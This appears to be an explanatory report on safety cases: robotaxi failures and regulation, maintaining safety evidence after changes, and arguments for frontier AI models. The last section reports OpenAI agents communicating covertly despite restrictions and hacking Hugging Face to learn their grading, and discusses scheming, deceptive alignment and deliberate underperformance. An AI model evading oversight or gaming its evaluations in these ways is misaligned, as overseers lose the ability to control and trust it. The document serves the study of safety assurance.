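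Regulators also need to hear about such failures. Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors for an outside review. According to Cruise, the review found that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video in meetings on 3 October but had not pointed out the dragging. The review did not establish that anyone intended to mislead. Even so, the episode supports Nancy Leveson's objection to letting a company choose what it tells the regulator.

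On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) by Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's driverless car project. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Many cars instead stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked intersections. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that Waymo suspended the service until the next evening.

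Waymo says its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). A car can request a confirmation check when it isn't sure of the safest choice, but the cars sent more requests than the company could answer, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and ten remote assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day each car asks once an hour, so about 13 requests arrive every minute and nobody waits long. If the power fails and every car asks for help within ten minutes, the assistants answer 200 requests in that time. The other 600 cars are still waiting, and the last of them will wait another half an hour.

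Waymo had included dark signals in its cars' operating conditions, and each car had a reasonable fallback. It seems nobody had tested that fallback with so many cars needing it at once. A test with one car and one dark signal would have gone well. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A signal failure and a lost connection are much harder to deal with together than separately. The article raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking the streets after an earthquake.

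Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts. Regulators could now add a checklist item requiring that remote assistance can cope when the whole fleet needs it. This would be a good item, but it would come after the event, just as the rule requiring a second mine outlet came after the Hartley disaster.

### What regulators now require

Besides a safety case, regulators can ask for a fixed test whose result anyone can check, such as a number of miles driven. They can also ask for an audit of whether staff follow the company's safety management system, which covers matters such as who can stop a launch and who investigates a near miss. Passing an audit doesn't show that the car is safe, but a company with a poor system is less likely to notice when its safety case is wrong.

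California uses many fixed requirements alongside a safety case. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the latest rules on 28 April, with some taking effect immediately and others over the following months. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones.

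These distances are much too short to give a useful estimate of the death rate. A car that completed both phases, 100,000 miles in total, without a death would rule out only death rates above about 2,750 times the human average used in the RAND calculation. The minimum mileage gives a company time to discover common problems and keeps the least prepared companies off the road.

Other fixed requirements deal with cars that get in the way. A company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency area, it must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. An inspector can check both requirements by timing the company's response, and an assurance argument would not improve either. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather its cars may drive in, so it can narrow an ODD that turns out to be too broad.

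The safety case must address at least 14 areas. Covington expects the DMV to evaluate the substance of each case, perhaps with outside technical help. Before allowing deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. Companies objected that the requirement went further than the usual industry definitions of a safety case, such as the one in UL 4600, but the DMV rejected the objection.

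California's DMV changed its definition of a safety case in response to comments. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department deleted the words "completed" and "compliance with" because companies must keep refining their safety cases and no single standard covers automated driving. That moved the rules away from checklist compliance. But a company has to submit only a description of how its evidence supports the case, since the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". A reviewer who sees only the description may miss a flaw in the tests behind it, such as an average that hides poor results in one condition.

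The United Nations has gone further in relying on arguments and audits. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle rules adopted common requirements for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor the vehicles on the road and fit them with equipment that records safety data.

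The draft required a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. A description of the ODD had to include geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft set general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical performance limits. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

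The June vote covered two legal instruments. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 leaves each country to decide whether to write the requirements into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent out the formal notice for Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and countries have six months from then to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month.

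Great Britain has the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 but not yet the full system for applying it. Under the Act, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances its maker intends, so the operational design domain (ODD) is part of the legal test. A statement of safety principles will guide these decisions. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) put a draft of the statement out for comment in June.

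The UK government's ten draft safety principles aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a minister's letter, adds that the principles will also guide a yearly evaluation of each fleet and that the government expects the full framework by late 2027. The provisions on taxi-like and bus-like services have already taken effect, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

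Both the British and the UN rules compare the car with a hypothetical careful and competent driver, for whom there is no crash rate. In comments to NHTSA on the UN draft, Consumer Reports (2026) asked for objective criteria for this comparison. It supports safety cases but warns that without independent review they could become a "documentation exercise", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its car is safe enough. Haddon-Cave found something close to this in the Nimrod case. Consumer Reports also wants manufacturers to keep meeting existing federal safety standards, so that safety cases add to fixed rules rather than replace them. This combination is sensible because a vehicle can need both good brakes and a sound argument that it will behave safely in fog.

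Under the UN draft's reporting rule, a car that stopped in the middle of a blacked-out intersection could count as a success. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or caused conflicts on the way. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists this proposal among the drafting documents.

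### What the crash figures support

Waymo has by far the best published record of any robotaxi service. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed study of its crash rates, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares Waymo's rates for eleven types of crash with human rates calculated from state data on mileage and police-reported crashes.

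Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reductions were 96% at intersections, 92% for crashes with pedestrians, and 82% for crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists.

Waymo did this research itself, but other data are consistent with it. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with recent cars that have driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to the review of earlier work in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

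Together these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes, on average, than human drivers in the areas they serve. The three cases above don't overturn that. A city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries on its ordinary streets should give these figures more weight than a well-written safety case supported by little data.

The average still depends on where the cars drive. IIHS found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) notes that inconsistent police reporting may explain some of the difference. Either way, results in a new city may differ from the average.

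By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, 89% of them in and around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and miles driven in Phoenix provide very little evidence about driving in snow.

Rare conditions have almost no effect on the average crash rate. Waymo's cars drove about 556,000 miles a day in the first half of 2026, so one day at that pace would account for about 0.2% of all the fleet's miles. If the whole fleet spent that day in conditions that made crashes ten times as frequent, the overall crash rate would rise by less than 2%, too little to notice in the published figures.

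Some failures would not appear in crash data, such as a car blocking an intersection for half an hour during a power cut, even if it delays an ambulance. California now collects data on immobilised vehicles as well as on collisions and miles driven.

There is also much less information about other companies. Because mileage data is lacking, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA. This can show that a company has an unusually large share of one kind of crash, but not whether it crashes often, because calculating a rate requires knowing how far the cars have driven.

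Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to collect those miles. It also wants each crash report to state whether the car was outside its ODD, whether it had begun moving to a minimal risk condition, and whether a remote assistant was involved. If companies also broke down their mileage by condition, researchers could calculate separate crash rates for fog, snow and dark traffic signals.

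## Keeping the evidence valid after a change, 2015 to 2026

Waymo's 271 million miles include driving from before and after the software update that followed the San Francisco power cut. The earlier miles are evidence about the earlier software, and they support a claim about today's cars only if the update did not change the relevant behaviour. Every safety case has this problem, because engineers collect evidence at one time and people rely on it later.

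The European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch on its first flight, in 1996. Its engineers had reused navigation software that worked well on Ariane 4, but the software depended on an assumption about the flight path that was false for the new rocket. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and a number became too large for the software to store. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) attributes several accidents, including this one, to inadequate analysis of a change.

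Evidence can become invalid even if nobody changes the system. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in the cabs of British trains. The safety case depends on drivers acting on the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. Because the equipment hasn't changed, nobody has an obvious reason to reopen the safety case. Other changes are easier to notice, such as a new regulatory requirement or a component that fails more often in service than its maker predicted. Aviation regulators, for example, added a requirement on thrust reversers after one deployed in flight on a Lauda Air aircraft.

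Machine learning adds other ways for evidence to become invalid. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that inputs can drift away from the training data and that some models keep learning after release. They conclude that a declaration of assurance must depend on continuing maintenance, including new tests at regular intervals or after particular events.

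### Finding and repairing the damage

The work depends on traceability, so the developer must already have linked each test result to its claims, version, equipment and conditions. When a change comes, Kelly and McDermid propose five steps:

1. Notice that something has changed.
2. Find the item in the argument that the change affects directly, such as a test result or a stated operating limit.
3. Follow the links to every claim that might depend on that item, and mark those claims as challenged.
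4. Choose a repair.
5. Work down from the highest damaged claim until each claim again has evidence beneath it.

A discredited test result casts doubt on the claims above it in the argument. A change in context usually affects more claims, because context also applies to everything below it. For example, if an air force starts flying an aircraft outside the limits in its safety case, every claim that assumes those limits is in doubt.

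These rules are deliberately pessimistic and flag some claims that the change has not affected, so an engineer has to examine each flagged claim. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for every decision that a change makes no difference, because a wrong decision can hide all the effects further along the chain.

To repair the argument, the developer can weaken the claim, narrow the conditions or find new evidence. If none of these is possible, the developer has to withdraw the system.

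Kelly and McDermid give the example of a nuclear reactor's control system that must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis software. The 2.7-second claim loses its support, but the tests still support the 5-second claim by a wide margin. If a corrected analysis gives 2.9 seconds, the engineers change that figure and leave the 5-second claim as it was. A safety case survives changes better if it has margins like this and more than one independent kind of evidence.

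### A new scanner for the fracture tool

Suppose the company behind the fictional fracture tool has answered the remaining doubts about version 2.3 and sold it to a hospital. The hospital then replaces one of its X-ray scanners with a model that none of the company's tests included. Following the links gives this result for images from the new scanner.

| Claim | How the new scanner could affect it | Status |
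|---|---|---|
| The tool detects at least 95% of fractures in readable adult images | It sharpens the edges of bones differently | Unsupported |
| The tool gives no result for patients under 18 | The tool reads the date of birth from the image file, and the new scanner may store it in a different place | Unsupported |
| The tool gives no result for unreadable images | The company set the quality check using images from older scanners | Unsupported |
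| A radiologist reads the rejected images in time | The tool may reject more images, which would lengthen the queue | In doubt |

The second row is the easiest to miss, because the scanner seems to have nothing to do with the patient's age. Someone can check it in an afternoon from a few files. Checking the detection claim takes much longer, because the new scanner produces images of about 40 adult fractures a month. Collecting 400 would take ten months, unless other hospitals with the same scanner model can help. In the meantime, the hospital narrows the permitted use by sending all the new scanner's images to a radiologist.

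When the company runs the test, the tool finds 368 of the 400 fractures, or 92%. The 95% confidence interval, about 88.9% to 94.3%, is entirely below the pass mark, so the company has good evidence that the claim is false for this scanner. If the new scanner took a quarter of the images, the hospital's overall rate would be about 95.4%, which would still pass.

The company can exclude the new scanner, or it can retrain the model on the scanner's images and release version 2.4. Retraining may repair the detection claim, but the company would have to repeat the tests for all the claims, including the tests on images from the old scanners. Kelly and McDermid warn that a repair can cause new damage elsewhere, so engineers have to trace its effects just as they trace those of the original change.

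All of this assumes that somebody tells the company about the scanner. A hospital's purchasing department may not know that the tool's evidence depends on which scanner is used. The company could avoid relying on the department by having the tool read the scanner's model name from each file and reject the file if that model is not on an approved list.

### Watching claims in service

Engineers traditionally wrote a safety case to get a system approved and did not expect to revise it often. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) explains that they assumed an argument that needed changing after the system entered service must have been invalid from the start. That assumption is too strict for a system whose surroundings change, because an argument that is sound at approval can be unsound a year later.

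Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli had proposed an alternative in 2015, in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. In a dynamic safety case, engineers decide which claims and assumptions are least certain, collect data on them while the system is running, and revise the argument or the system when the data no longer fit, aiming to do so before an accident happens. The paper explains the idea with an aviation example but does not test whether it prevents accidents.

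UL 4600, the standard for driverless vehicles, gives developers a practical way to collect such data, called a safety performance indicator. This is a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, the developer might count how often the car first detects a pedestrian too late to stop gently. If the count goes over the limit, the developer has reason to think the claim is false, even if the car has never hit anyone. UL 4600 then requires the developer to work out what else is affected and update the safety case, although Cârlan et al. note that no standard explains in concrete terms how to do this.

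Indicators can be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the hospital had kept using the fracture tool on the new scanner's images and compared its answers with radiologists' final reports. With 40 adult fractures a month, it would expect one or two misses a month at the old detection rate and about three at the new one. If it investigated whenever there were four or more misses, it would have a false alarm in about 5% of months at the old rate. At the new rate, it would have an alarm in only about 40% of months, so the first alarm would take two and a half months on average. By then the tool would have missed about eight fractures. The approved list of scanners would have prevented all of these misses, so an indicator is better as a backup, for changes that nobody thought to block.

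In 2024 researchers proposed dynamic safety cases with such indicators for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Knowing what to measure is harder for these models, because people find uses for them that the developer never considered. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for more research on when and how developers should update a safety case after releasing a model.

### Approving changes in advance

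Regulators have to decide which changes need a new review. If every update needed one, a manufacturer might delay a useful correction to avoid the paperwork. A US law passed in 2022 lets the FDA approve some changes to a medical device in advance, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The manufacturer describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan.

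The FDA's current guidance on change control plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then release each planned change without a new application. Some changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

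The fracture tool's maker could have planned to retrain the AI model for new scanners. The plan might require images of 400 adult fractures and 400 healthy wrists from each new scanner model, a detection rate of at least 95% on that scanner model alone, and a repeat of all the tests on older scanners. The maker would probably still need to submit a new application to extend the tool to children.

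Such a plan combines an argument with a checklist. The maker has to explain to the FDA why the tests would be enough, and its engineers can then follow the agreed steps for each update. This makes approval predictable without discarding the reasoning. But the plan covers only the maker's own changes. In the example, the hospital changed the scanner, and the plan could not help until the maker found out. The agreed tests may also become inadequate. If doctors began to trust the tool so much that they stopped looking at images it had cleared, 95% might no longer be high enough, but an update could still pass every test.

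Other countries may follow the American approach. In August, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which sets out principles for regulators that want to adopt such plans. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that over the following 12 months the FDA aims to finish its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, which has been in draft since January 2025, and to draft advice on generative AI. The FDA (2026) had asked in August for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after they go on sale.

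### What firms do when something changes

The best evidence on everyday practice is the survey by de la Vara and colleagues. They received 97 valid responses from people in 28 countries who had worked on assessing how changes affect safety evidence in fields such as aviation, railways and cars.

When the safety case changed, 56% of respondents who answered the question worked out the effects without automation, for instance by reading documents and asking colleagues. The figure was 68% for changes to assumptions and operating conditions, the kind of change that destroyed Ariane 5. This was the highest for any of the 14 kinds of record in the survey, compared with 32% for changes to source code.

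The results also suggest that many firms did not keep their safety cases up to date. Changes to requirements, designs and test specifications typically led to an impact analysis in most projects, yet 29% of respondents said that changes had affected the safety case in few projects or none. De la Vara and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may have made their changes before they wrote the safety case, or that the changes may not have affected the argument, but they suspect that many practitioners do not manage changes to safety cases adequately.

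Half of the respondents said they had insufficient tools in most or all of their projects, but the survey found no strong relationship between more automation and fewer difficulties. One respondent complained that records contained links with no explanation, which made it hard to know whether a change undermined the reasoning. Somebody has to write down why each piece of evidence supports the claim, because software that follows links faster would not solve this problem.

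The respondents volunteered and answered before modern machine learning was common, so the percentages may not apply to AI companies today. About a third said that evaluating a change took a long time in most or all projects, but the survey did not measure hours or money. Good figures on what it costs to update the safety case for an AI product in service, or how long the update delays a release, are hard to find, so nobody can say with much confidence how much automation would save.

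### Automating the decision to proceed

The case for automation is strongest when releases are frequent. If each update might affect 40 claims and an engineer needs 15 minutes to judge each one, a weekly release would require ten hours of review. Releasing every working day would require 50 hours a week, more than one full-time engineer could do. A company in this position will be tempted to skip the review and leave its safety case out of date, which is worse than having software update it imperfectly.

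Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) proposes building the safety case into the software that tests and releases an AI system. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record containing the property's name and description, the measurement method, the result, the conditions and a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested. When a file changes, the software finds the records that depend on it and checks only those. A fixed policy then determines whether the result is "Go" or "NoGo", whereas in a traditional process a person would approve the change.

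Zhao demonstrates the method on a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. The chatbot has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%, and the company adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%. The software calculates the new accuracy without testing the combined set:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92

This is correct for the documents as a whole, but it may not be for the ones people use. People often ask about recent events, and if 80% of their questions concerned the new documents, the average accuracy of the material behind the answers would be 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 80%, or 83%. The formula assumes that people use all the documents equally, and a policy that checks only whether 0.92 is high enough does not test that assumption.

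The second half of the demonstration covers the chatbot in service. The policy limits factual errors to 3% and requires an automatic return to the previous version if they exceed 4%. After several weeks, the error rate in a sample of 1,000 answers rises from 2% to 5%, and the software restores the previous version. Zhao suggests that errors rose probably because users had started asking about topics the documents covered poorly. Restoring the previous version is a sensible response to a bad update, but it may not help with this problem, and could increase errors if that version has fewer documents. An engineer who asked why the errors had increased might have added documents or made the chatbot decline questions on those topics.

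The main objection to automating the decision is that the software checks only whether a number has crossed a limit, and the reasons for choosing that limit can stop being true while the number still looks good. If nobody reconsiders those reasons, the safety case becomes a list of thresholds, and passing it is automated checklist compliance. Zhao partly accepts this objection, suggesting that the policy could also require an expert's signed review for matters that are hard to measure, such as whether a system's values are acceptable.

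Assurance case practitioners seem to share the concern about numbers. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners, who preferred qualitative methods and had doubts about calculating confidence. Their most common methods were review by colleagues, looking for defeaters and comparison with checklists. The researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts, and the practitioners' preference does not show that human reviewers catch more mistakes.

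Human review can also become less careful over time. An engineer who receives 40 alerts a day, nearly all harmless, may start dismissing them as automatically as the train driver cancels the buzzer. The critics do accept some use of software. Kelly and McDermid built a tool to trace the effects of a change, and found tool support vital for all but trivially simple arguments. In their method, though, the tool only prompts the engineer, who decides which effects are real.

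It would be reasonable to let software withdraw permission but require a person to restore or extend it. The fracture tool could refuse images from an unfamiliar scanner at once, and an engineer would later decide what evidence was needed to accept them. This limits the harm from a bad threshold and lets people concentrate on decisions that increase the risk. It works only if withdrawing permission is safe. A hospital can send those X-rays to a radiologist, but a company that suspended its whole fleet of driverless cars mid-journey could block a city's streets.

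## Safety cases for general-purpose models, 2024 to 2026

A safety case for the fracture tool or a robotaxi can begin by saying what the product is for, but developers of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude have no such starting point. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a general-purpose model as one created "without an explicit consideration of the final system" that will contain it. One customer may use the model to plan school lessons and another to write software for a bank.

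The operating conditions are just as open. Nobody can list every document that people will paste into a chatbot in the way that a hospital can list its X-ray scanners. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser, make this harder. A person gives the agent a goal and it chooses the steps, some of which may be uses that neither the person nor the developer had in mind.

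Exclusions help less for a general-purpose model than for a narrow product. A developer can easily write "no help with cyberattacks", but a request to find a program's flaws may come from its owner or from a thief, in the same words. The fracture tool could check a date of birth, whereas a general-purpose model would have to infer the user's intent.

### Limiting the claim to one deployment

Two papers from 2024 proposed ways to write safety cases for general-purpose models. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes that the developer argue that one system, in one setting and for a limited period, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer doesn't have to show that the model is safe in general. The paper describes catastrophes as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths".

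Suppose a company wants to rent a coding agent to 50 banks for six months. The company first describes everything that affects the risk, including the agent, the software that checks the agent's output, and the rules on who may log in. It then lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the agent disabling a national payments network. Next it states and defends its assumptions, for instance that nobody will steal the model and run it elsewhere.

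The company then divides the whole into subsystems. One subsystem might be a single bank's agent together with the software that checks its output. For each subsystem, the company looks for ways it could cause a catastrophe without meaningful help from the others, and argues that each is improbable enough. If the chance is at most 1 in 100,000 for each bank over the six months, the chance that any of the 50 does so is at most

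50 × 1/100,000 = 1/2,000

This holds even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of them happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

The sum leaves out harm that requires several subsystems acting together. For example, one bank's agent might publish faulty code that the other 49 then copy. Clymer and colleagues therefore add a last step, in which the developer looks for dangerous interactions and argues that these are improbable too. Recent events suggest this step deserves a lot of attention. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an old wiki website to communicate with each other during evaluations, despite restrictions on such communication. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this communication.

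*Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". It suggests that both companies and governments could use safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made them a research subject in 2024.

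Limiting the claim makes an otherwise impossible safety case feasible, though still difficult, but the limits have to hold in practice. If the company with the coding agent opens it to the public after two months, it needs a new case, because the old one depended on who could log in. A developer that lets people download its model can't set an end date for its use.

### Arguing that the model is not capable of the harm

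What researchers call an inability argument avoids the problem of listing uses. If a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, it doesn't matter who is using it or why.

A developer making such an argument about cyberattacks would start by identifying the ways a model could contribute to one, such as finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program. It would identify the skills each requires and choose easier test tasks that need the same skills. Then it would test the model with good tools, careful instructions and several attempts, since a poor result from a badly equipped model is weak evidence of what an attacker could get from it. If the model still failed the easier tasks, the developer would infer that it would fail the real ones.

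If a model fails all 60 test tasks, the 3/*n* rule lets the developer be 95% confident that it would succeed at less than 5% of tasks of that kind. An attacker with 100 targets might find even a 5% success rate very useful. The safety argument also assumes that the test tasks are easier than real attacks, that nobody will soon discover a better way to use the model, and that the model did not deliberately underperform. The developer has to state and support each of these assumptions.

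Inability arguments stop working once models acquire the ability to cause harm, as the most capable models have in cybersecurity. Models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI had preliminary evidence before releasing Astra that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. A developer in that position has to argue instead that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, or that the model would not try to.

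*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument of the second sort. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for them. The sketch makes four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
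2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting in which people use it can tolerate some errors.

The second claim is a scientific hypothesis, which the sketch presents as one of several open research problems. The fourth claim is an operating condition. A company that asks an AI system for 1,000 research ideas can tolerate a few dishonest ones if people check them before acting, but it could not accept the same error rate from a system that controls a power station. So even an argument about a model's honesty needs to specify where people will use the model.

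### York's BIG argument

Habli and colleagues think the 2024 proposals focus too much on the model. Their proposal, BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded"), combines four arguments in one safety case, written in GSN.

| Argument | What it has to support |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The people affected, or their representatives, can accept the trade-offs between safety and other values such as privacy and fairness |
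| System safety | The whole system controls its hazards, for instance through backups, monitoring and human oversight |
| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one job meets the safety requirements for that job |
| General-purpose model | The developer has tested the model's dangerous capabilities and put limits on them |

The second and third build on SACE and AMLAS, York's earlier methods for autonomous systems and machine learning. Much of the other work on frontier models has focused on the fourth.

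They join the arguments because a capability causes harm only in some setting. Their example is a Google DeepMind threshold, which a model reaches if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. For harm to occur, somebody must also want to hurt people and have access to materials and a laboratory. A safety case that names these conditions can consider controls on them as well as on the model.

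The BIG argument is most useful to an organisation that builds a product on somebody else's model, such as a hospital that uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes. The developer's tests may show that the model gives little help to a terrorist, but that does not show whether it will leave a penicillin allergy out of a summary. The hospital needs its own tests on notes like those it keeps, and a plan for what a doctor does when a summary looks wrong. It also has to know which of the developer's findings still apply after it has added its own instructions and documents.

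It is harder to see how the argument helps a developer decide whether to release the model, because most of the hospitals and other organisations that will use it are not yet customers. The developer could state conditions for customers to meet, much as the maker of an aircraft part states the loads the part can bear. But someone would need to enforce those conditions, and the history of model cards suggests that many developers would not even write them down.

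Habli and colleagues illustrate their argument with examples from several fields, but they do not test whether it leads to safer products.

### Three objections from safety engineers

In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, all at York, criticised the work on frontier models more directly in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say this work uses the name "safety case" and its reputation but leaves out much of what made the method useful. The 2024 papers justify safety cases partly by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power. That justification fails if frontier work uses the name without those industries' practices.

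The first of three objections is that *Safety case template for frontier AI* rests the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough. The criticism is fair, because the claim is far too broad for test results alone to support. But every argument, including the example that Feakins and colleagues draw, eventually reaches claims that rest directly on evidence. Those claims need to be narrow enough for the evidence to support them, such as "the model failed these 60 tasks", which can rest on a test report. An author can fix the overly broad claim without abandoning the template.

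The second objection is to a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that regulators could turn successful safety arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should change with the system and its setting, and that regulators adopted the method to get away from rigid rules. Their concern is reasonable because AI is advancing quickly. A standard based on the inability arguments of 2024 would have been out of date by 2026, at least for cybersecurity.

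Still, turning arguments into standards can work. If Rushby is right, DO-178C is an argument that a committee turned into a list of objectives, and it has an excellent record. Feakins and colleagues also want some standards, and suggest that frontier AI could benefit from something like the safety integrity levels that car makers use, which set stricter requirements for more dangerous functions. The disagreement is mainly about timing, since a standard works only if the technology stays the same long enough for people to learn how it fails.

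The third and most important objection is that Clymer and colleagues focus on the decision to deploy a finished model, which Feakins and colleagues think is too late. In their comparison, an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and not crashing in tests is only part of the evidence. A safety case for a model should likewise cover what the developer put in the training data, how it trained the model and what it does after release. Bishop and Bloomfield gave the same advice about ordinary software in 2000.

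Events a few months later strengthened this objection. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. A safety case for releasing the model to customers would not have covered this, because the agents did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. Clymer and colleagues had said developers could adapt their framework to training decisions, but did not work out how.

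Feakins and colleagues illustrate their proposal with two hazards. One is a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. They divide the argument about each hazard into what the developer does during development, at deployment and afterwards.

For weapons, the argument is that a developer can't remove every dangerous document from its enormous training set, so it trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Someone with the authority must then accept the remaining risk or fund further work to reduce it.

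This clearly records who decided what, but it is not yet a reason to believe the remaining risk is small. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. If the rate in use were 0.5%, a million tasks would still include 5,000 cases of scheming. The argument would also need evidence that the rate is the same in use as in tests.

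Feakins and colleagues run into another difficulty when they estimate risk in the normal way, by multiplying probability by severity. If a model had even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, the severity could be treated as infinite, which would make the risk infinite too. They turn to a principle from British safety law, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer may stop reducing a risk when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works well for a factory but is much less help when everyone could die, because almost no cost would be disproportionate to preventing that, and the people who bear the risk don't decide when to stop reducing it.

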